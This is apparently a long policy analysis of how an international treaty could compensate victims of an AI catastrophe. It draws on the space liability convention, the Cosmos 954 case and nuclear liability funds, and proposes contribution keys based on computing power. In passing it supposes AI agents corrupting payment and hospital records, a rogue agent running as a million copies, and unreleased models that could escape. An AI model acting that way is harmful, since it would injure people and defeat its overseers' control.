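### The Space Liability Convention

Space law goes much further. Under the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), a state that launches an object is "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The injured country does not have to prove fault. The convention sets no cap on compensation, which must restore the victims to the position they would have been in without the damage. The launching state escapes liability only to the extent that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence.

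Victims do not have to sue in the launching state's courts, because their own government can claim for them through diplomatic channels. If the two governments cannot settle within a year, either can request a three-member claims commission. The commission's award is binding only if both governments have agreed to that, and is otherwise a recommendation.

The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board that broke up over Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canada spent about C$13.97 million on finding the debris and cleaning up, according to its statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Canada claimed C$6.04 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

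The payment was therefore about half of the claim and a fifth of the cost. *After the Fall*, an analysis of the case, explains that Canada claimed only its extra costs, not what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, and did not ask for interest. Talks began almost a year after Canada made the claim. The April 1981 settlement did not expressly acknowledge Soviet liability.

The case is modest evidence that home-state liability can work. The Soviet Union, a superpower, paid Canada, a weaker country, within about three years, but the sum was tiny and the Soviet Union admitted that the satellite was its own. Even so, Canada complained that Soviet officials gave no warning and took months to answer urgent questions about the reactor.

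After an AI catastrophe, the records showing which model was involved might all be in state A, whose government would owe $80 billion if they proved the case. A treaty would need to require developers to keep such records and governments to hand them over.

### The 2006 principles on allocating loss

The nearest equivalent for other dangerous activities is the *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The principles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm in other countries. They give the main role to the "State of origin", meaning the state where the activity takes place or that otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it.

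The developer's home state should make the operator strictly liable, require it to hold insurance and, where appropriate, set up an industry fund. If these sources can't cover the compensation, the state should ensure that more money is available. Foreign victims should have remedies at least as good as those of victims at home.

This is much weaker than a duty on the home state to pay the remaining $80 billion. The principles are not binding, and the International Law Commission's commentary says the state is "not necessarily obliged" to pay the compensation itself. It could raise the money from industry, or tax customers if there are too few operators to form a pool, as may be the case with AI. Less than full compensation can also count as adequate, so a negotiated settlement well below $80 billion might satisfy the principles.

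Much of the damage in the example might fall outside them, because they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". Deaths in hospitals with corrupted records might qualify, but it would be harder to argue that money lost through corrupted payment systems does.

The commission had considered a stricter rule. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that his predecessor as the commission's special rapporteur, Julio Barboza, at first wanted states to be strictly liable. Critics objected that the activities were lawful. Barboza later proposed that the operator be strictly liable and the state be liable only if it failed in its own duty of care.

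In the Cosmos claim, Canada argued that absolute liability was already a general principle for high-risk activities. The claim was settled without a ruling on that argument, and by 2006 the commission had found that states accepted such liability essentially only for outer space.

### Recent legal writing on AI

Legal writing on AI from 2025 and 2026 deals mainly with a state's duty to prevent harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though nobody knows how likely it is. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to act against serious harm. They acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about exactly what the principle requires.

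*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the non-profit Partnership on AI, suggests that states arguably have a duty to take care over AI agents developed or deployed on their territory. This duty would cover malfunctions as well as misuse. But an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm.

An injured state would also have to prove causation. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct from whether the link between the two was direct and foreseeable enough to hold the state responsible. In the example, the injured states might have to show that a proper inspection would have prevented the catastrophe and that A should have foreseen damage of this kind.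 That would be very hard if even the developer had not expected the failure.

Luo (2026), who writes about hostile AI operations that fall short of armed force, argues against relying solely on liability after the damage is done. Luo would combine a duty of care with controls on computing power. These controls would involve the countries that host the data centres as well as the headquarters state.

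The rules lead to very different results for state A:

| Rule | If A supervised the company carefully | If A was careless |
|---|---|---|
| General international law | A owes nothing | A owes compensation for harm its carelessness caused |
| The 2006 principles | A should ensure that more money is available | The same, plus any claim under general law |
| The space rule, if states extended it to AI | A owes full compensation | A owes full compensation |

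A duty of care might help victims when a government has ignored obvious dangers. But states would need a new treaty to make the developer's home state pay regardless of fault.

### Which state is the home state?

The treaty would have to define the home state, and for AI the obvious tests can point to different countries. Suppose the company has its headquarters in A and runs its model on servers in B, as before, but trained it in a rented data centre in C. State D has examined the model and licensed it for use in its hospitals.

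| Test | Home state | Reason to choose it | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | A | It can give orders to the managers and tax the profits | The company can move |
| Place of training | C | It can inspect or stop the training | Training may be spread over several countries |
| Location of servers | B | It can shut down the machines | The company can quickly switch to servers elsewhere |
| Licensing authority | D | It examined the model and could have refused a licence | Other states could avoid liability by not licensing anything |

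The server test could be especially unfair to poorer countries. Pemmaraju describes a similar dispute over the Bhopal disaster in India, where gas escaped from a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Developing countries did not want to answer for risks that a foreign company managed and that they had no means of assessing. Barboza suggested in 1989 that a state should be accountable only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the risk. He later proposed presuming that the state knew unless evidence showed otherwise, but this did not satisfy the developing countries.

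The location of a developer's headquarters is the best starting point for identifying its home state, because the state where it is headquartered can regulate its decisions about training, release and security together. The treaty would also have to consider where the people who control the model actually work. Otherwise, a company could choose its home state by registering a subsidiary there. Members could also agree in advance on a list of developers and their home states, much as members of the Brussels Supplementary Convention keep a list of reactors.

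Under the Space Liability Convention, several states can be liable for the same space object, which avoids having to choose one. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, has someone else launch it, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If several states take part, the injured state can demand the full amount from any of them, and the state that pays can recover part of it from the others.

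Suppose A, B and C had agreed to divide any such bill 70:20:10. The injured states could collect all $80 billion from A, which would then ask B for $16 billion and C for $8 billion. If B refused to pay, A, not the victims, would bear the loss. But the injured states could also collect the full amount from B, which might have earned very little from hosting the servers. Few countries would accept data centres on those terms. A more reasonable rule would make A liable first and charge B or C only if they had failed in a duty of their own, for example by refusing to shut down a dangerous model.

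Space lawyers now face the same question. McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* asks whether a software developer's home state could be responsible for damage that the developer's AI causes in space.

### Models that anyone can download

All four tests become harder to apply once a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Suppose the company in A publishes its weights, and a group in state E removes the model's safeguards and causes the catastrophe. The 2006 principles define the operator as whoever is in command or control at the time of the incident. That would be the group, so the state of origin would probably be E, which might not have known that the group existed. A could have stopped the release, but it cannot recall the weights now that they are public.

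The space convention suggests a different answer, because a launching state remains liable for an object even after losing control of it. If the treaty treated publishing the weights like a launch, A would remain liable for what others did with them. This would give A a strong reason to examine a model before its release, when it can still prevent the harm. Holding A liable becomes less fair as other people alter the model, so the treaty might set a time limit, like the five years in the Future of Life Institute's bill.

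A and E could also share the liability. If two countries' space objects collide and the debris harms a third country, the convention can make both liable to it. They divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish each one's share of the fault. Under the same rule, A and E might owe $40 billion each.

### Could the home state pay, and would it?

A small home state might have to borrow the money. If a country with an annual output of $500 billion borrowed the $80 billion at 3% interest and repaid it over 20 years, it would owe about $5.4 billion a year, or just over 1% of current output. That would be painful but possible, provided lenders still offered such terms after the catastrophe.

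Supporters of home-state liability could reply that a government should not host a developer whose risks it cannot cover. The government could require the developer to buy more insurance or pay a fee in advance. This is reasonable, but it would favour developers in the richest countries. A tier of compensation funded jointly by states, above the home state's payment, would let smaller countries compete without facing an unlimited bill.

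A powerful state might be able to pay and still refuse. Just Security notes that injured states may turn to international courts, sanctions or the United Nations Security Council, but that there is no central enforcement and political divisions often keep the council from acting. If the refusing state were a permanent member of the council, it could veto action against itself.

Even if the home state might refuse to pay, a clear rule strengthens the injured states' position, as it did for Canada. They would not have to prove that A had been careless and could focus on the amount owed. Refusal would also threaten a joint fund, because a powerful home state would probably be one of its largest contributors. But a state that might pay $16 billion as its share of a joint tier could well refuse to pay $80 billion alone.

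Companies might also move to countries that had not joined the treaty. The International Law Commission argues in its commentary that operators should not be able to seek "safe-havens" where they can avoid paying for damage. Member states could refuse to let a developer sell in their markets unless a member state accepted liability for the damage it caused. The old home state could also remain liable for models released before the move, so that victims would still have a government to compensate them.

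These measures, like a levy on sales, would have little effect on a developer that moved to a non-member state and then gave its new models away.

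## How contributions could be divided among states

A joint tier for AI would need a contribution key, a formula that sets each state's share. The nuclear keys are based mainly on the thermal power of a state's reactors, which has no obvious AI counterpart. A good substitute would rise with the danger that a state's AI industry creates, be something other governments could check, and be something a state could not lower just by rearranging ownership.

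How contributions are divided matters because states differ so much. Tran recalls disputes over whether a country with few or no reactors should be responsible for larger and riskier installations in other countries, and expects a similar debate about AI.

### What could replace thermal power

| Measure | What it captures | Who could check it | How a state could lower its share but not the risk |
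|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power located in the state | Capacity to train and run models there | Customs offices, chipmakers, inspectors | Its developers rent servers abroad |
| Computing power its companies own | Control over that capacity | Auditors, chipmakers | Its companies rent chips, or hold them through foreign subsidiaries |
| Frontier models or licensed developers | Number of possible sources of a catastrophe | Licensing authorities | It raises the licensing threshold, or its developers merge |
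| AI revenue of its companies | Commercial success and ability to pay | Tax authorities, auditors | Its companies book sales abroad or label them as something else |
| Use of AI by its people and firms | Benefit from AI and exposure to it | Survey organisations, AI companies | It under-reports use, or its users switch to downloaded models |

Computing power located in a state is the closest match to thermal power, because it consists of physical machines in buildings that need a lot of electricity. Outsiders can also estimate it without the state's help. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news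 report on the same data).

Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A government whose companies had bought chips in breach of American export controls would be unlikely to declare them under a treaty.

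The treaty would also have to specify the unit for measuring AI capacity. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their combined performance, because many of its chips are weaker models. Counting data centres would be worse, because China would owe less than Britain. The Federal Reserve (2025) put the number of data centres in 2024 at 4,049 in the United States, 484 in Britain and 379 in China.

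A state might try to lower its share by driving data centres away. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, found that the cost of producing computing power differs by only 12–20% across 85 countries, mainly because everyone buys the same hardware at world prices, so a heavy charge could tip the choice of location. But the charge would probably be light. A 1% annual chance of having to contribute $75 billion would cost a state an average of $750 million a year, about 0.1% of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026 (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). Their paper, *The Compute Coalition*, estimates that a one-year delay costs a single 100-megawatt data centre more than $500 million, so companies will care much more about how quickly they can get power than about the charge.

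The bigger loophole is that a developer can stay where it is and rent servers abroad. Counting the computing power that a state's companies own anywhere in the world would only partly close it. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but it also notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A country could therefore have a share of zero even if it had a leading developer, as long as that developer rented all its computing power.

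Ownership can also be a poor guide to what a government controls. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the activities of companies headquartered in a country and the activities on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of an activity is enough alone to show that the government is in control.

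If headquarters determine the home state, the most consistent measure would be the computing power that a state's developers use, wherever the machines are and whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a first attempt to estimate this for the leading developers. A treaty would need more reliable figures, so developers would have to give auditors access. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and disclose the totals, with an independent auditor checking them. Their proposal is meant for slowing AI development, but a contribution key could use the same records. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*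 already breaks down one developer's computing power and promises access for outside evaluators.

Counting models or developers looks simpler, but it gives a modest model from a small laboratory the same weight as the most capable one in the world. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) reports a count by White House economists in which the United States had 154 of the 331 models trained with more than 10^23 operations as of 2024. That is 47%, far below its share of computing power. The count also misses models that a developer keeps to itself, which could still escape or be obtained by people who would misuse them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, notes that Anthropic's latest charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026.

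Revenue has the opposite bias. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some of that income comes indirectly, through cloud services and advertising, and governments could argue for years about how much of it to count. Like a levy on sales, a key based on revenue would miss developers that give their models away, so some of the riskier states would pay too little.

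GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China control most of the infrastructure. A formula that divided contributions by AI use would mostly measure who might become a victim. GDP already measures that fairly well, and governments publish it.

Measuring how capable a state's models are would be more direct. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the pretraining loss of their models, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss does not reflect the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and generally favours the measure as a research tool. Finished models can be tested instead,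 but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. A contribution key also has to produce shares, and governments cannot add up capabilities as they can megawatts or chips, because two mediocre models are not equivalent to one dangerous model.

### How well does computing power measure risk?

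That leaves computing power as the strongest candidate, and the case for it is reasonable. Developers need thousands of chips to train a frontier model and many more to run it for their customers. A rogue agent that can run as a million copies is also more dangerous than one that can run as ten. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train them. A key based on computing power would at least assign the largest contributions to the right two countries.

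But capability is now less closely tied to computing power. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more chips, has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's report on a post by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish.

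A country with 0.2% of the world's AI chips could train a model with 10^26 operations in three months, if its engineers knew how. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it averages 40% of that rate, it performs about 3 × 10^21 in 90 days, so a developer needs some 32,000 H100s. That is about 0.2% of the world's AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If computing power replaced thermal power in the Brussels key, that 0.2% would add about $130 million to the country's share of a $100 billion layer.

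This complicates more than contribution keys. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply points out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more than 10^26 operations.

There are other reasons to keep computing power as a basis for dividing contributions. Developers need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods, as well as for the final training run. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many new methods help mainly in large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a method barely reduces the computation needed for a run of 10^20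 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A country with few chips could therefore copy the method and gain little from it.

A more basic problem is that a chip used to rank advertisements would count as much as one used to train a frontier model. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI computing power is held outside the top laboratories. Thermal power is also a crude measure, but every megawatt counted comes from a reactor. Computing power is therefore good enough to show which states should pay the most, but it is a poor basis for deciding, as a key must, whether one state should pay twice as much as another.

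### A $100 billion layer divided among seven members

In the following illustration, seven members share a $100 billion layer, which they pay after the developer and its home state have paid whatever they owe. The European Union counts as one member, and the low-income state is hypothetical.

| Member | GDP | UN rate | Share of world AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $31 trillion | 22% | 72% |
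| China | $19.5 trillion | 20% | 10% |
| European Union | $21 trillion | 22% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | $4 trillion | 4% | 1% |
| Japan | $4.4 trillion | 6.9% | 2% |
| India | $4 trillion | 1.1% | 1% |
| Low-income state | $20 billion | 0.003% | 0 |

The GDP figures are rounded estimates for 2025, and the UN rates are rounded from the scale for 2025 to 2027. The American and Chinese shares of computing power come from Epoch AI. The European share comes from the data behind the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), which cover known AI clusters in July 2025. The British, Japanese and Indian shares are assumptions, though small numbers seem right because Epoch AI described the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal in May 2025. The remaining 10% of computing power is in countries outside the group, so the United States has 80% of the members'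 combined total.

Computing power takes the place of thermal power in both nuclear keys. Under the Brussels key, for example, the United States has 36.9% of the members' GDP and 80% of their computing power, so it owes:

$100 billion × (0.35 × 36.9% + 0.65 × 80%) = $64.9 billion

The 1997 key requires a price per unit of computing power, and the example uses the price at which the seven members would raise exactly $100 billion without a cap. Each state's cap is its UN rate plus eight percentage points, as in the early years of the 1997 convention. The cap does not apply to the home state of the developer that caused the catastrophe, so the capped column assumes that the developer was not American. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

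| Member | Brussels key | 1997 key, no cap | 1997 key, capped | GDP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9 | 75.4 | 30.0 | 36.9 |
| China | 15.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 23.2 |
| European Union | 11.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 25.0 |
| United Kingdom | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Japan | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| India | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Low-income state | 0.008 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 54.6 | 100 |

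These results depend heavily on the data. The Federal Reserve's figures give the United States 69% of computing power and China 18%, but they cover only 10–20% of world capacity and understate Chinese capacity. Using them in the uncapped 1997 key would lower the American contribution by about $7 billion and raise China's by about as much. The two governments would have good reason to dispute which dataset the treaty should use.

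If China stays out, the layer remains $100 billion under the Brussels and GDP keys, and the other members pay more. Under the 1997 key, the price per unit stays the same, so the fund shrinks.

| Member (without China) | Brussels key | 1997 key, no cap | 1997 key, capped | GDP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.3 | 75.9 | 26.7 | 48.1 |
| European Union | 14.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 32.6 |
| United Kingdom | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
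| Japan | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Low-income state | 0.011 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.031 |
| Total | 100 | 88.9 | 39.7 | 100 |

If the United States stays out and China joins, the results change far more:

| Member (without the United States) | Brussels key | 1997 key, no cap | 1997 key, capped | GDP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 49.0 | 10.8 | 5.6 | 36.8 |
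| European Union | 28.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 39.7 |
| United Kingdom | 6.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Japan | 10.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| India | 6.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| Low-income state | 0.013 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.038 |
| Total | 100 | 20.0 | 14.8 | 100 |

Without the United States, the uncapped 1997 key would raise four fifths less money. The Brussels key would still raise $100 billion, by more than doubling the European Union's contribution and tripling those of China and Japan.

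### No key suits everyone

Under the uncapped 1997 key, the United States would come close to insuring itself. If a catastrophe with only American victims used up the whole $100 billion layer, the United States would provide $75 billion and other states $25 billion. Other states would provide $35 billion under the Brussels key and $63 billion under the GDP key. The United States could afford its $75 billion, about 0.24% of its annual output, but it would get little protection in return.

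The United States would also owe the same amount if a Chinese developer had caused the catastrophe. China would pay $12.5 billion into the joint layer, and the United States would pay six times as much. Under a risk-based key, states pay according to the risk they are assumed to create, regardless of who is at fault. This is tolerable only when no single member's share dominates.

The cap addresses that objection but leaves less money for victims. It cuts the fund by 45% with all seven members and by 55% without China, compared with 29% in the nuclear example with one large member. A cap shrinks the fund more when the industry is more concentrated, and AI is far more concentrated than nuclear power.

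Dividing contributions by GDP alone would avoid both problems but create another. The European Union would pay $25 billion, although it has about 4% of the world's AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon cluster in Indiana. India would pay four times as much as under the 1997 key. If losses fell roughly in proportion to GDP, each member would on average get back what it paid, so the division is fair enough as insurance for potential victims. But Europeans and Indians could reasonably object to paying for a risk that American and Chinese companies create and profit from.

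A home-state tier, which charges a government only when one of its own developers causes a catastrophe, can ease this with less reliance on computing power. Nobody has to estimate the risk in advance, because the states whose developers cause more catastrophes will pay more. If that tier is large, the joint tier above it can be shared by GDP alone. Suppose the home state pays the first $50 billion of the layer and all the members, including the home state, share the rest in proportion to GDP. The amounts are again in billions of dollars.

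| Developer's home state | United States pays | China pays | European Union pays | United Kingdom pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68.5 | 11.6 | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| China | 18.5 | 61.6 | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 18.5 | 11.6 | 12.5 | 52.4 |

Under this arrangement, the United States would pay $68.5 billion when an American company is at fault and $18.5 billion when a Chinese or British company is. That seems easier to defend than charging it $75 billion in every case. The European Union would pay half of what it would owe if contributions were based on GDP alone. The fund would still total $100 billion, provided the home state pays.

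This arrangement is hard on smaller home states. Britain's $52.4 billion would be 1.3% of its GDP, while a home state with a GDP of $500 billion would owe about 10%. The treaty could cap the home-state tier at, say, 1% of GDP and let the joint tier cover the difference. Britain would then pay $40 billion in the home-state tier, and the members would share $60 billion instead of $50 billion. The other members would be subsidising small countries with large developers, so they might want a say in how those countries license the developers.

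### Who should be exempt

Exempting the poorest states would cost very little. The low-income state owes $24 million under GDP alone, its most expensive key, and $8 million under the Brussels key. Exempting 25 such states would cost about $600 million of the $100 billion. The 1997 convention's original exemption would not have covered this state, because its UN rate of 0.003% is just above the minimum of 0.001%. An AI treaty could exempt states with somewhat higher rates.

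The 2026 amendment excuses every state without reactors, but an AI treaty should base its exemption on income, not computing power. Almost every country has some AI chips, so an exemption based on computing power would need a threshold. It would also excuse rich countries. As of June 2026, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found no major publicly known AI chip concentrations in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Under the nuclear conventions' contribution formulas, such countries pay little of the risk-based share anyway, but if the joint tier relied on GDP, exempting them would remove billions of dollars from it.

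### Keeping the key up to date

Reactor capacity changes slowly, so the 1997 convention could fix a price per megawatt and leave it unchanged for decades. AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At a fixed price per unit of computing power, a $100 billion fund would grow to $330 billion after one year and nearly $1.1 trillion after two. Finance ministries would not agree to that, so an AI treaty would have to set the total first and then divide it, as the Brussels convention does.

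The members' shares would change more slowly, but enough to matter. The United States took 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 72% since 2022, but planned construction would reduce its share. In the Federal Reserve's data, which leave out China's plans, the United States had 83% of existing capacity outside China in July 2025 and would have 54% if companies built every cluster planned by 2030. Many of these projects are little more than announcements, but the Gulf states, India and South Korea could plausibly become large contributors within a few years of joining.

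The treaty should therefore update the shares automatically, perhaps every six months, rather than by amendment, which a single member could block under rules like those of the 1997 convention. The updates would use an agreed list of data centres or audited records of use. Averaging each state's share over the last four counts would reduce the incentive to move servers just before a count. Another advantage of a joint tier based only on GDP is that it would need none of these measures.

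### A reserve for victims abroad

The 1997 convention reserves half of its fund for foreign victims. For AI, such a reserve would matter mainly if most of the damage were in the state where the catastrophe began, and in that case it would work poorly with a formula that bases each state's contribution on risk.

Suppose an American developer causes a catastrophe that leaves $200 billion of losses after the lower tiers have paid, $180 billion in the United States and $20 billion in other member states. All the victims share the first half of the $100 billion fund at the same rate, so Americans receive $45 billion and foreigners $5 billion. The foreign victims then recover their other $15 billion from the half reserved for them, which leaves $35 billion unused. If the members never have to pay that remainder, as the IAEA reads the 1997 convention, they contribute $65 billion in all. The United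 States would pay $49 billion of this under the uncapped 1997 key, more than its own victims would receive, even though nine tenths of the damage was American. It would pay $24 billion if contributions were based on GDP alone.

A reserve would also require courts to decide where each loss occurred. This is usually clear when fallout lands on a farm, but much less clear when an Irish payment company loses the records of customers in twenty countries, because the loss could have occurred in Ireland, in the customers' countries or in both.

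Countries without an AI industry may still want some assurance that the home state's victims will not take most of the money. A smaller reserve for foreign victims, perhaps a fifth of the fund, would have paid them in full in this example, with $8 billion coming from the shared part of the fund and the remaining $12 billion from the reserve. The treaty should also say plainly that any unused part of the reserve goes to victims in the home state.

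## Whether a shared fund could be large enough

The $100 billion layer in the seven-member example was an invented figure. It is more than 50 times what the Brussels scheme provides for a nuclear accident, and it might still be too small.

### What reactor accidents cost

Japan's latest official total for the Fukushima accident is ¥23.4 trillion, or about €149 billion at the exchange rate of the time. It comes from 経済産業省's *東京電力の賠償費用等の見通しと交付国債の発行限度額の見直しについて* (2023), a paper from the economy ministry, and has four parts:

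- ¥9.2 trillion to compensate residents, businesses and other victims
- ¥4 trillion to decontaminate land
- ¥2.2 trillion to store the contaminated soil and waste
- ¥8 trillion to decommission the wrecked plant

A liability treaty would not cover decommissioning, which is the operator's own loss. Excluding it leaves ¥15.4 trillion, or about €98 billion. The total also omits most of the cost of decontaminating the worst-affected zone, because the Japanese state pays for that separately.

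The official total was ¥6 trillion in 2011–12, ¥11 trillion in 2013 and ¥21.5 trillion in 2016. The latest increase came partly from new compensation guidelines, which entitled about 1.48 million people to more money. The ministry also added about ¥300 billion for the effects of releasing treated water into the sea, after which some countries restricted imports of Japanese seafood.

Japan is still paying for the Fukushima nuclear accident. By March 2026 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had paid ¥11.7 trillion in compensation, including decontamination costs. It estimated the final bill at ¥13.8 trillion, and Japan's Board of Audit expects that to rise, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026). Decommissioning is much further from completion. TEPCO and its state-backed funder expect preparations for removing the melted fuel to take 12 to 15 years, according to their recovery plan,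 原子力損害賠償・廃炉等支援機構と東京電力ホールディングス's *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026).

There is no agreed total for the losses from Chernobyl. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, cited estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades. Belarus alone estimated its losses over 30 years at $235 billion. These figures include resettlement, health care, and the value of farmland and forests that people could no longer use. High inflation and unstable exchange rates make the conversion into dollars unreliable.

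IRSN (2014), the French nuclear safety institute, estimated what an accident at one reactor would cost France. In its severe accident, filters and delays limit the release of radioactive material. In its major accident, the release is massive. Its median estimates, in billions of euros, are:

| Cost | Severe accident | Major accident |
|---|---|---|
| On the plant's site | 10 | 15 |
| Contaminated land | 11 | 110 |
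| Health effects, lost crops, relocation and other radiological costs | 9 | 54 |
| Lost tourism, food sales and other exports | 50 | 180 |
| Effects on the country's electricity supply | 44 | 88 |
| Total (rounded) | 120 | 450 |

NucNet's *Nuclear accident in France could cost more than EUR 400 billion* puts the €120 billion at 6% of French GDP. SEJ's *Major Nuclear Accident Would Cost France $580 Billion* puts an earlier €430 billion estimate for the major accident at 20% of GDP.

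The institute roughly estimates that a severe accident could cost €50 billion to €250 billion and a major one €200 billion to €1,000 billion, depending on the size of the release. The estimates leave out losses in other countries, although those losses are a main reason for having a treaty.

The institute's totals are higher than most earlier estimates because they include indirect losses. *Massive radiological releases profoundly differ from controlled releases* (Pascucci-Cahen and Momal, 2012) argues that any omission makes the accident look cheaper than it is. Counting indirect losses is right for deciding how much to spend on safety, but a compensation fund would not owe all of this money. If a hotel far from the contamination lost guests who were merely nervous, a court could well reject its claim.

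The radiological costs, including contaminated land, are the closest to what a liability treaty covers. They total €20 billion for a severe accident and €164 billion for a major one. The next table compares the estimates with the Brussels total of €1.5 billion and with the SDR 600 million (about €740 million) that the 1997 convention would provide if its fund had reached the size its designers hoped for.

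| Estimate | Amount | Covered by €1.5 billion | Covered by SDR 600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe French accident, land and radiological costs | €20 billion | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| Severe French accident, all costs | €120 billion | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Fukushima without decommissioning | €98 billion | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Fukushima, all costs | €149 billion | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Major French accident, land and radiological costs | €164 billion | 0.9% | 0.5% |
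| Major French accident, all costs | €450 billion | 0.3% | 0.2% |

### A prompt minimum

Defenders of the treaties usually say that they guarantee victims a prompt and certain minimum, not full compensation. This defence is fairly good for a severe accident, in which up to 10,000 people would have to leave their homes, according to NucNet. The €1.5 billion available under the Brussels convention would come to €150,000 for each of them. The defence is weaker for a major accident, which SEJ reports would displace about 100,000 people, leaving €15,000 each. IRSN estimates that emergency measures alone would cost €3 billion in that case, twice the Brussels amount.

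The treaty minimum might not be paid promptly, since neither treaty sets a deadline for contributions. A national government can also provide much more money. By 2012, Japan had authorised up to ¥5 trillion of state support for Fukushima compensation, roughly 30 times the Brussels total at the exchange rate of the time. A treaty minimum is most useful to victims whose own government could not provide that much, or who live outside the country that caused the damage.

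### What an AI catastrophe could cost

Estimates for AI are much weaker because there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. The best substitutes are scenarios in which many computer systems fail together.

In October 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payments system disrupts business around the world. Lloyd's estimated that the world would lose $3.5 trillion of economic output over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. The scenario does not depend on AI, but it resembles the earlier example in which AI agents corrupt payment systems and hospital records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes an AI catastrophe that causes about $100 billion of direct damage and possibly several trillion dollars of lost output.

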